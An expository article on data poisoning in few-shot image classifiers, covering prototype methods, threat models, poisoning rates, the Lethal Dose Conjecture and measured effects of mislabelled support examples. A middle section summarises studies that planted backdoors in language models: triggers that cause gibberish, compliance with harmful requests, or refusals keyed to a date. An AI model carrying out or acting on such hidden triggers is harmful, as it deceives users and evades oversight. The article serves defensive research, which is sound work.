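# Data Poisoning in Few-Shot Classification and Its Detection by Trainers and Auditors

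## How few-shot classifiers learn, and where poisoned data can enter

Few-shot classification is the task of learning new categories from a handful of labelled examples of each. An ordinary image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of examples per category, and for some categories, such as rare species and unusual diseases, nobody has that many. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. It is a worry in few-shot classification because when a classifier learns a category from five pictures, tampering with one of them corrupts a good part of what it learns.

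Researchers disagree about how easily people can spot wrong labels in a few-shot training set, which may contain only five pictures. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) give the common view that wrong labels are so prominent in a small set that victims can easily detect and correct them. In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) printed 25 labelled images, ten of them mislabelled, and invited readers to find the ten, which they thought could be difficult even for people who know the objects well. Judging between these views requires knowing how the classifier uses its few examples to make decisions, and who can check those examples.

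### A task with 25 photographs

Suppose a conservation group wants to sort photographs of five New Zealand birds: the kea, the kaka, the kakapo, the takahe and the weka. It has five labelled photographs of each. (The kea and the kaka are closely related parrots, and a beginner can confuse them.)

Researchers call this a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. These N × K examples, here 25 photographs, are the support set. A query is an unlabelled photograph that the classifier must assign to one of the five classes. Random guessing gets one query in N right on average, which is 20% here.

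Each such task, with its own support set and queries, is called an episode. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues introduced episodes in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), arguing that a network should train under the conditions it will meet in use. Their procedure draws a few classes at random from a large labelled dataset, then a small support set and a batch of further examples from those classes. It adjusts the network to classify the batch better, given the support set, and repeats with a new draw. This stage is called meta-training. The same paper introduced miniImageNet, a dataset of 100 classes with 600 small images each, which became a common benchmark.

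Researchers also use episodes for testing. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) averaged each result over 600 episodes, each with five randomly chosen classes and 16 queries per class, for a total of 48,000 predictions. This is a sound way to compare methods, but it is much less informative about the conservation group's own 25 photographs, which may be an unusually good or bad sample. The group also has no queries with known answers, as every benchmark does, because it would probably have put any extra labelled photographs in the support set.

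Learning therefore happens in two stages. First, somebody trains an encoder on a large dataset that need not contain any of the five birds. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called the image's features. Meta-training and ordinary pretraining are two ways to train it. Then the trainer adapts the trained encoder to the 25 photographs. The trainer is whoever assembles the support set and fits the classifier.

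### Adapting to the support set

The simplest way to adapt is to average. In the method known as ProtoNet, which comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, the encoder *f* turns each support photograph into features, and the mean of a class's features becomes its prototype:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(\mathbf{x}_i^{(k)})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the *i*-th support example of class *k*. A query **x** then gets a probability for each class that falls with its distance *d* from that class's prototype:

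$$p(y=k\mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp\left(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_k)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_j)\right)}$$

The distance is usually the squared Euclidean distance. If a new photograph is at distance 1 from the kea prototype, 3 from the kaka, 4 from the kakapo and the takahe, and 6 from the weka, the formula gives the kea a probability of about 0.81.

The support set affects the classifier only through five class averages, with nothing else to fit at this stage. Snell and colleagues also showed, by expanding the squared distance, that this classifier is linear in feature space, with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and a constant term $-\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$ for each class. A shift in one photograph's features therefore directly changes the weights of its class. On miniImageNet, the method reached 68.2% accuracy in 5-way 5-shot tasks and 49.4% with a single example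 per class, where that example alone determines the class average.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, changes the network's own parameters instead. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, start from parameters θ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With a single step,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

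where $L_S$ is the classification loss on the 25 photographs and α is the step size. One step from an arbitrary starting point would achieve very little, so the work lies in finding a good θ. In each practice episode the algorithm takes the step, measures the loss of the adapted parameters θ′ on fresh examples of the same classes, and moves θ in the direction that lowers this later loss. Finn and colleagues describe the aim as a starting point from which small changes in the parameters bring large improvements on a new task. That sensitivity comes with no check on the labels, though. If one of the "kea" photographs shows a kaka, its gradient enters the sum like any other.

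A more conventional recipe does without practice episodes. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder on a set of base classes in the ordinary way, froze it, and then trained only a new final layer on the support set. In their variant Baseline++ each class *j* has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$, and a query's score for the class is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the query's features:

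$$s_j = \frac{f(\mathbf{x})^{\top}\mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert f(\mathbf{x})\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}$$

The weight vectors are rather like prototypes, except that training may place them somewhere other than the mean. Surprisingly, this simple method was competitive with the best meta-learning algorithms of the time on miniImageNet and on a dataset of bird species. Linear probing is even simpler. It computes features with a frozen encoder and fits an ordinary linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to them.

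The frozen encoder is now usually a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that a company trains once and thousands of users adapt. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to bring each image's features closer to those of its caption in a shared space. Meta's DINOv2 learns from images without captions. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes the typical user as someone who downloads a few images per class from the internet, runs them through the encoder and fits a small classifier on top.

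The small classifier can be as simple as a logistic regression. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) compared one well-regularised logistic regression, fitted on the frozen features of a newer encoder, PE-Core-L, with the published results of 74 papers, most of which adapt the same CLIP model. The regression beat every earlier result, averaging 87.1% accuracy with one image per class and 91.4% with sixteen across 11 datasets, one of which has a thousand classes. They attribute most of the gain to the better encoder. Once the features were computed, fitting took about a tenth of a second per dataset on average.

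Their regression also uses the names of the classes. The text encoder turns "a photo of a kea" into a vector in the same space as the photographs, and the classifier can treat that vector as extra training examples. For CLIP-type encoders, Bensaid and colleagues found that a class name helped about as much as four to eight labelled images. Class names also matter for poisoning, because altering the photographs does not change the vectors for the names.

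### What an attacker wants, and how to measure it

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. Both differ from the better-known attack of altering an input when the model is used. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) explain in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* that, in few-shot learners, an altered query affects only the prediction for that query, while an altered support set can corrupt every prediction that follows. The attacker can do this after meta-training, without changing the encoder.

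An attack that lowers overall accuracy until the classifier is useless is what NIST calls an "availability" attack. Oldewage and colleagues study this case. A targeted attack is narrower, and aims to get one particular photograph misclassified while everything else works as before. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present in the input, and behave normally otherwise. A smuggler who wanted kakapos to pass for wekas might poison the training data so that the model labels any bird beside a small yellow tag a weka, then put such a tag beside the kakapos. A backdoor therefore requires control over some of the training data and over the inputs at the time of use.

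The aims differ in how visible they are. General damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, provided someone has labelled queries with which to compute them. A backdoor is meant to leave those figures alone, so researchers report two numbers for it. With *h* for the finished classifier and *T*(**x**) for the input **x** with the trigger added, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as follows:

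$$\text{benign accuracy} = \Pr[h(\mathbf{x}) = y] \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[h(T(\mathbf{x})) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

Benign accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. A successful backdoor needs both to be high. In tasks with few classes, the attack success rate can be well above zero even without a backdoor. If the test includes equal numbers of queries from all five classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger still scores 20%, because a fifth of the birds really are wekas, the target class. Some experimenters leave the target class out of the test for this reason.

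Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the altered examples have wrong labels, such as a kakapo photograph with a yellow tag added in the corner and the label "weka". In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker manipulates only the images or the choice of images. (NIST instead defines clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, but an attacker who could change the labels may still choose to leave them correct.) A mislabelled example is any example whose label is wrong, and most probably don't come from an attacker. Liang and colleagues list automated annotation, ambiguous images and human error among the causes. A trainer who finds a kaka labelled "kea" can't tell from that example alone whether the error was deliberate.

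The poisoned share is the fraction of the data an attacker has altered. It needs a stated denominator, because one altered kea photograph is 20% of its class but 4% of the whole support set.

### Who can touch the data, and who can see it

The supplier is whoever provides the examples, such as a photo-sharing site, a volunteer or a contractor who does the labelling. Suppliers may control the images, the labels or both. Wang and colleagues assume the strongest kind of supplier, an attacker who can rewrite both the image and the label of a limited number of support examples and who fully knows the encoder and the learning algorithm. Even this attacker cannot change the number of examples in each class, which the trainer sets.

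It seems reasonable to assume that a supplier has full knowledge of a public encoder, though the same assumption would be generous for a private one. Anyone can download CLIP, and if most of the field builds on one version, a supplier who guesses that version can compute exactly the features that the trainer will compute. Experiments are needed to show what happens when the guess is wrong.

The trainer, whom the attack literature calls the victim, holds all 25 photographs with their labels and can inspect, replace or relabel any of them, but may lack the expertise to judge whether a label is correct. For example, a group that bought its labels from a bird specialist because it could not tell a kea from a kaka would struggle to check the specialist's work.

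An auditor is someone other than the trainer who examines the data, the model or both, and auditors vary greatly in what they can access. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model, and defenders who can examine the model's internals from those who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Having only inputs and outputs is common. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), CLIP is typically a frozen component of a larger system, where defenders lack its parameters, its gradients and a clean set of validation images.

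### Why studies trust the encoder and suspect the photographs

Poison can enter at either of the two stages of learning, and the BadEncoder attack uses the first, pretraining. In the version that *BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses as a test case, the attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder while pretraining it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The victim then trains a classifier on clean photographs of house numbers. The trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel white square in the lower right corner of the image, and the attacker's label is one of the victim's digit classes. The victim's examples are all genuine and correctly labeled, so searching them would not reveal the attack.

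Most studies of few-shot poisoning set this route aside and assume a clean encoder with an untrusted support set. Liu and colleagues reason that the large datasets for the first stage are public and generally clean, and that reputable organisations publish encoders that users can adopt directly. Support examples are harder to get because of privacy, copyright and rarity, so a practitioner who cannot collect enough trusted ones will settle for risky ones. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) also point out that users gather task data from many sources of uncertain reliability.

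Suspicion of the support set is reasonable, although Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no opportunity to poison the examples when they are few and come from a trusted source. A conservation group that took its own 25 photographs, for example, would only need to worry about its own mistakes. Trust in the encoder seems less justified. It made more sense for miniImageNet, a fixed collection that researchers know well, than it does for models trained on data from the open web. NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use.

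Still, assuming a clean encoder helps isolate the problem. Any poison in the classifier must then have come from the 25 photographs and their labels, and a good enough inspection of them could in principle find it. If the encoder were poisoned, no inspection of the support set would be enough.

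## What share of the data one bad example makes up

In an N-way K-shot task, one bad example is 1/K of its class and 1/(NK) of the support set. The gap between these two fractions grows with the number of classes. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the figures for CIFAR-10, an ordinary training set.

| Training set | Examples | One bad example, share of its class | One bad example, share of the set |
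|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 5-way 5-shot | 25 | 20% | 4% |
| 5-way 16-shot | 80 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 1,000-way 16-shot | 16,000 | 6.25% | 0.006% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% |

For a classifier that works with class averages, a bad example's share of its class is more informative than its share of the whole dataset. A kaka photograph labelled "kea" has a weight of 1/K in the kea prototype, where K is the number of photographs labelled "kea", however many other species are in the task. In a set of 25 photographs, the smallest poisoned share above zero is 4%, so a rate of 1%, which is common in experiments on large datasets, is impossible.

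### Share of the class and share of the set

Liu and colleagues put the poisoning rate of a 5-way 5-shot task at 20% when one image in each class has a wrong label, and say that the rate in ordinary classification is usually below 10%. The second figure is reasonable and perhaps even high, since earlier backdoor research mostly used rates of 5% or lower, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). That research assumed that an attacker who doesn't control the training has to avoid alerting whoever does.

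But it takes five bad images to make up 0.2 of the whole set. A single mislabelled photograph makes up 0.04, well inside the range for ordinary training. Few-shot and ordinary training therefore differ clearly in the share of one class that a bad example makes up, but much less in its share of the whole set.

Liu and colleagues also use "0.2" in two senses. In their dirty-label experiments, it means one altered image from each of the five classes, or 5 of 25. In their clean-label experiments, it means one altered image from the target class alone, or 1 of 25. They calculate the clean-label rate over the target class's five images because a clean-label attacker can only use images that belong to that class. Comparing the two kinds of attack at a rate of 0.2 therefore means comparing five altered images with one.

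Relabelling can shift the class share again. If a dirty-label attacker puts the trigger on one photograph of each of the five birds and labels all five "weka", that label then covers nine photographs. Four of the nine (44%) show other species, although the attacker has altered only 20% of the set.

The same ambiguity occurs outside few-shot learning. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) redefines the poisoning rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class. It sets this rate at 0.5 for two such attacks because at 0.1 they succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time. In a balanced ten-class dataset, half of one class is 5% of the data, so a reader who took 0.5 as a share of the whole dataset would overestimate the amount of poison tenfold.

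### Small sets drawn from a large source

A trainer rarely knows how many of the 25 photographs are bad, but may have some idea of how reliable the source is. Suppose that 1% of the bird photographs on a photo-sharing site have wrong labels, and that the conservation group draws its 25 at random. Then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one bad photograph}] = 1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

About 78% of such sets are entirely clean, just under 20% contain one bad photograph, and between 2% and 3% contain two or more. The average share of bad photographs is 1%, but each set is either clean or at least 4% bad, with at least 20% of one class wrong. By contrast, a dataset of 50,000 photographs from the same site would contain about 500 bad ones, and almost never fewer than 430 or more than 570, so it would have nearly the same rate as the site.

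What this means in practice depends on the stage of learning. If 1% of the labels in a meta-training dataset are wrong, then about 22% of the 5-way 5-shot episodes have a wrong label in the support set. With 16 queries per class as well, an episode uses 105 images, and about 65% of episodes contain an error somewhere. That sounds bad, but over tens of thousands of episodes random errors pull the parameters in different directions and partly cancel. (An attacker's errors might all pull the same way, and those would add up.)

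If 10,000 people each download 25 photographs from the site, roughly 7,800 get a clean set and the other 2,200 get at least one wrong label. An auditor who looked only at the average accuracy of all 10,000 classifiers would see a small drop and might not notice that it falls entirely on those 2,200 users.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but real errors tend to cluster. If one careless contributor uploaded most of the bad kea photographs, and people tend to download a contributor's pictures together, fewer sets contain an error, but the affected sets contain several. An attacker who can guess which photographs the group will pick doesn't have to rely on chance.

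### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Whether 4% or 20% is a dangerous share depends on how much clean data the task needs. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a given query correctly with some chosen probability, then no learner trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than on the order of *N/n* bad ones. The tolerable share would then be at most about 1/*n*, whatever the size of the set.

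The intuition is similar to the sampling calculation above. If one example in *n* is bad, a random batch of *n* examples, just enough to learn from, contains one bad example on average. For *n* = 25, the chance that the batch contains at least one is about 64%. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The attack succeeds if it reduces the learner's accuracy on that query to the level of guessing.

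Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the rule for several simplified tasks. One of them, "bijection uncovering", resembles few-shot classification with a perfect encoder. Every photograph of a species has the same features and no two species share features, so the learner can sort the photographs into *k* piles without labels. It needs the labels only to match names to piles. The proof considers only learners that get the names from the data, meaning that if two names are swapped throughout the training set, they also swap in the learner's answers. This excludes a learner that always answers "kea".

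The first half of the proof concerns clean data. If the labelled examples include a kea, the learner can name the kea pile. If they include no kea and some other bird is missing as well, the learner has no grounds for choosing between the missing names, and is right at most half the time. Putting the cases together gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{2}{k}\right)^{n}$$

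For five species and 90% accuracy, *n* must be at least 4. For larger *k*, the necessary *n* grows in proportion to *k*.

The second half gives the attack. If the learner usually gets keas right, there must be some other name, say "kaka", that it gives to keas no more than 1/*k* of the time. The attacker swaps the labels "kea" and "kaka" on every photograph of either bird. By the symmetry condition, the learner now calls a kea a kea exactly as often as it used to call it a kaka, which is no better than guessing. The swap alters 2*N/k* examples on average. So the clean data needed grows like *k*, while the share of bad examples the learner can tolerate shrinks like 1/*k*, as the conjecture requires.

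With 25 photographs and five species, 2*N/k* is 10. This is an upper limit on how many wrong labels any learner could withstand, and some learners fail with far fewer. A learner that names each pile by majority vote is fooled if just three of the five keas are labelled "kaka". A cleverer learner could use the fact that no two piles have the same name and choose the assignment of names that agrees with the most labels. Defeating that learner outright takes six wrong labels. Three, six and ten are all "on the order of *N/k*", which is 5 here, so the conjecture doesn't distinguish between them, although the difference matters a great deal to a group with 25 photographs.

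Another of the proofs models real, imperfect encoders a little more closely by treating each class as a round cloud of features (an isotropic Gaussian). The number of clean examples needed is then at least on the order of *k*/Δ, and the tolerable share of poisoned examples is at most on the order of Δ/*k*. Δ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as the query becomes equally distant from the two nearest class centres. A kea that looks rather like a kaka therefore needs more clean examples to be classified correctly, and a smaller share of poisoned ones can cause an error. A better encoder, which separates the two birds more clearly, should make the classifier somewhat more resistant to poisoning as well as more accurate.

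The conjecture has limits as a practical guide. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that *n* is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and that the hidden constants can make a big difference. They also think the rule is too pessimistic when attackers can only insert examples and want to lower overall accuracy. The constants matter especially in few-shot learning, because people use it when they have barely enough data, so *N/n* is a small number such as 1 or 3. Depending on the unknown constant that multiplies it, the classifier could survive several bad examples or none.

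In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who alters a share η of the examples to get one known query wrong. They measure the complexity of the task by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that the available classification rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that when some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is on the order of *d*η. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that when no rule does, the best achievable excess error is about √(*d*η), up to logarithmic factors. Both results depend on the product of *d* and η, so the effect of a given share depends on the complexity of the task.

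They explain why *d* appears with the example of a learner who must predict one more toss of one of *d* coins with unknown biases, after *n* tosses in all. Each coin accounts for about *n/d* of the tosses. An attacker who may alter a share η of all the tosses can alter only those of the coin in question, and so corrupt a share *d*η of its record. (The full proof also draws the biases at random so that the learner can't infer one coin's bias from the others.) Likewise, with five birds instead of five coins, an attacker who alters 4% of the support set can corrupt 20% of the kea examples.

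### When the count matters more than the share

There is good evidence that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share when planting backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each set in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the phrase.

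The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown and found rises above 200.

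The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model using a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

One plausible reason is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they teach the model nothing that contradicts the backdoor. If an ordinary kea photograph has the wrong label, though, every correctly labelled kea is evidence against it. The result is also consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which puts an upper limit on the share of poisoned data that the best possible defence can tolerate. These models had no defence, so a far smaller share could be enough to corrupt them.

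The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is near-constant only within limits. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studies the family of training methods that includes CLIP, 300 poisoned images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the attack stayed effective in datasets of up to about a million, but the additional clean data weakened it at two and three million. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of backdoors and leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

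At the other extreme, a single poisoned example, the smallest possible share of the data, can be enough for a backdoor attack. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and for a common type of neural network under certain conditions, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual training examples. They deliberately did not examine whether a defender could detect the poisoned example.

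Even when the number of poisoned examples is fixed, an attack's success depends heavily on which ones the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on small datasets with between 2 and 9 poisoned examples among 100 to 1,000 clean ones. They tested three backdoors, including one that makes the model refuse harmless requests whenever a certain date appears. Across the three, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were in the poison set, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples held fixed. For the refusal backdoor with nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones, randomly chosen sets averaged 20% success and a carefully chosen set reached 80%.

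The effects of single examples also don't simply add up. In a smaller version of the refusal experiment, with 200 clean examples, the researchers built up sets one example at a time. These sets achieved 0% success with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, but four copies of the strongest single example achieved 0%. Seeing little effect from a few random sets of four is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the worst set of four.

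The training procedure can change how often an attack succeeds, even when the poisoned examples and their share of the data stay the same. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the chosen poison sets the same. Attack success fell to 0% when every training step used all the data, but it still reached up to 71% in individual runs when each step used a small random batch, which is the usual practice.

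These experiments used language models, and a classifier with a frozen encoder and five prototypes has far less capacity to store a backdoor. But the poison sets are similar in size to those in few-shot learning. There seems to be no good reason to assume that one altered photograph among 25 is as harmful as another.

### What one can infer from a poisoning rate

The rate is most useful for general damage, where bad examples compete with good ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law,

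$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They also proved that, if everything varies smoothly, a small share ε moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat at the best parameters for clean data, so a small move raises it very little, and the damage grows as ε². Doubling the share would then quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Both *C* and *a* also changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A rate can therefore predict general damage once somebody has measured the curve for that model and data, but a curve measured on another model may mislead.

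The same share of poisoned examples can do much more damage on one dataset than on another. Suya and colleagues used the best attacks known at the time against linear classifiers, inserting poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. Accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points on distinguishing handwritten sixes from nines, by about 9 points on a dataset of dog and fish pictures, and by more than 30 points on the Enron spam dataset. The drop was smallest on tasks with compact, well-separated classes, particularly where the attacker had little freedom in what to insert.

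Equal rates are also hard to compare across training sets of different sizes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) held the rate at 1% while varying the size of the dataset and found no consistent trend. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) tested retraining sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The standard attack did more harm in the larger sets at every poisoning rate, and it barely worked with 100 examples. If small sets were fragile because each bad example makes up a larger share of them, equal shares should have done about equal harm.

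A high rate of wrong labels is weaker evidence of detectability than it looks. Five wrong labels among 25 photographs and 10,000 among 50,000 are both 20%, and in either case a sample of 25 photographs will almost certainly include a mislabeled one. But the conservation group has then checked its whole support set, while the owner of the larger dataset has 49,975 photographs left. A complete check is possible because the support set is small, and it would be just as possible if only one label were wrong, a rate of 4%.

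## What mislabelled examples do to the classifier

A wrong label harms a few-shot classifier by moving a prototype, and the amount of harm depends on what the photograph shows. If one of five photographs labelled "weka" is mislabelled, it usually does more damage if it shows a kea than if it shows a pigeon, even though either would make up a fifth of the class.

### Where the prototypes go

Let $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ be the average features of all photographs of species *k*, or the species' centre for short, and let $\bar{\boldsymbol\mu}$ be the average of the N centres. Suppose that a share *a* of the photographs under each label show the other species, in equal proportions. On average the prototype is then

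$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{c}_k] = (1-a)\boldsymbol\mu_k + \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\boldsymbol\mu_j = \bar{\boldsymbol\mu} + \left(1-\frac{aN}{N-1}\right)(\boldsymbol\mu_k-\bar{\boldsymbol\mu})$$

The second step works because the other centres add up to $N\bar{\boldsymbol\mu}-\boldsymbol\mu_k$. Every prototype moves straight towards the common centre, and its distance from that centre is multiplied by 1 − *a*N/(N−1). For five bird species with one wrong photograph in five, this factor is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 with two wrong photographs, 0.25 with three, and zero with four, because each label then covers all five species equally.

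This shrinkage is less harmful than it looks. The boundary between two species lies halfway between their prototypes. If all the centres are equally far from the common centre, moving every prototype inwards by the same factor leaves the boundaries exactly where they were. The classifier becomes less confident, but it ranks the classes in the same order for every query. (If the distances are unequal, the boundaries shift somewhat in favour of the outlying species.)

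Most of the damage therefore comes from departures from the average, because each mislabelled photograph shows one of the other four birds, not an equal mix of them. Suppose the weka class contains one kea and all the other labels are right, and measure positions along the line from the kea centre, at 0, to the weka centre, at 1. The weka prototype moves from 1 to 0.8, so the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Keas between 0.4 and 0.5, which look somewhat like wekas, are now misclassified.

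Each prototype averages only five photographs, so their odd poses and lighting also shift it a random distance from its expected position. Mislabelling draws the prototypes together without reducing these random errors, so a given error is more likely to change a prediction.

A beginner who confuses keas with kakas makes a worse kind of mistake than random mislabelling. If the two species exchange a share *a* of their labels, then on average

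$$\mathbf{c}_{\text{kea}}-\mathbf{c}_{\text{kaka}} = (1-2a)(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{kea}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{kaka}})$$

The halfway point between the two prototypes stays where it was, but the prototypes move closer together. Their separation falls to 0.6 of its original value when 20% of the examples are mislabelled and to 0.2 at 40%, compared with 0.75 and 0.5 when mislabelling is spread evenly. At 50% the prototypes coincide, and beyond that each lies on the other's original side of the halfway point.

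The pigeon is an outlier, an image from outside the task. If the outliers under every label come from the same pool, they pull all the prototypes towards the same point on average, so the separations between prototypes shrink only by the factor 1 − *a*, which is 0.6 when 40% of the examples are outliers. Mislabelling spread evenly across the other classes gets closer to this milder effect as the number of classes grows, because N/(N−1) approaches 1. With a thousand classes, a random wrong label is hardly more misleading than an outlier.

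### The measurements

Liang and colleagues first measured these effects in few-shot classifiers. They built 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and the larger TieredImageNet, replaced one, two or three of the five images under each label, and averaged accuracy over 10,000 test episodes. To compare the classifiers on equal terms, they used the same frozen encoder, a small four-layer convolutional network, for all of them except MAML, which has to train its own.

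In the main experiment, the wrong images came at random from the other four classes, but each label had to have more images of its true class than of any one wrong class, even when three images in five were wrong. The table gives accuracy on miniImageNet, where guessing would score 20%.

| Classifier | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
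| Baseline++ | 67.9% | 61.9% | 51.9% | 38.4% |
| Linear classifier | 66.7% | 58.4% | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| MAML | 63.3% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.0% |
| Nearest single example | 55.9% | 47.3% | 38.7% | 29.2% |
| ProtoNet without the wrong examples | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% |

When one image in five was mislabelled, ProtoNet lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy, the linear classifier 8.2 and MAML 10.0. ProtoNet averages the examples in each class, which limits a bad example's influence to its share of the class, whereas a method that fits the examples more freely can adjust its decision boundary to fit each one. This may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, since Baseline++ also trains its final layer and did about as well as ProtoNet.

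The last row is what Liang and colleagues call the oracle, a ProtoNet with the mislabelled examples removed. A mislabelled example misleads the classifier and also takes the place of a correct one, and the oracle has only the second problem. At 20% noise it scored 66.1%, so about 2.2 points of ProtoNet's loss came from having four correct examples instead of five, and the other 3.7 came from the misleading example. The misleading effect accounts for 62% to 66% of the loss at all three noise levels. A trainer who deletes the mislabelled photographs can therefore expect to recover less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy at 20% noise, and needs correctly labelled replacements to recover the rest.

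Liang and colleagues write that even a single noisy example can be destructive, but their 20% condition has five, one under each label. If their effects roughly add up, a single wrong label among the 25 would lower accuracy by a little over one point on average, mostly for one or two species. Even the full 5.8-point drop would be hard to detect in practice. A conservation group testing on 50 spare labelled photographs would measure an accuracy of 65% with a standard error of nearly 7 points, and would have no clean classifier for comparison.

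The harm also depends strongly on the number of examples per class. With one wrong image under each label, ProtoNet lost 13.8 points in 3-shot tasks, 5.8 in 5-shot tasks and 1.9 in 10-shot tasks. Most of this difference arises because one image is a larger share of a smaller class. When the share of wrong images was fixed at 20%, the loss was 5.8 points with five examples per class and 4.5 with ten. At 40%, it was 16.9 and 14.1.

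The algebra correctly predicts which kinds of error do more harm. With 40% of the labels wrong, ProtoNet scored 57.1% when the wrong images were outliers, 51.4% when they came at random from the other four classes, and 47.8% when all the wrong images under each label came from one other class. Liang and colleagues call this last condition paired noise. No two labels had the same source of wrong images, but the classes did not always swap images with each other. For example, keas might be labelled "weka" while kakas were labelled "kea".

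The distinction hardly matters for a typical kea. If the species centres are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 1 between any two, a query at the kea centre is at squared distance *a*² from the kea prototype and (1−*a*)² from the prototype of the class that received the keas. The difference is 1 − 2*a* in either case.

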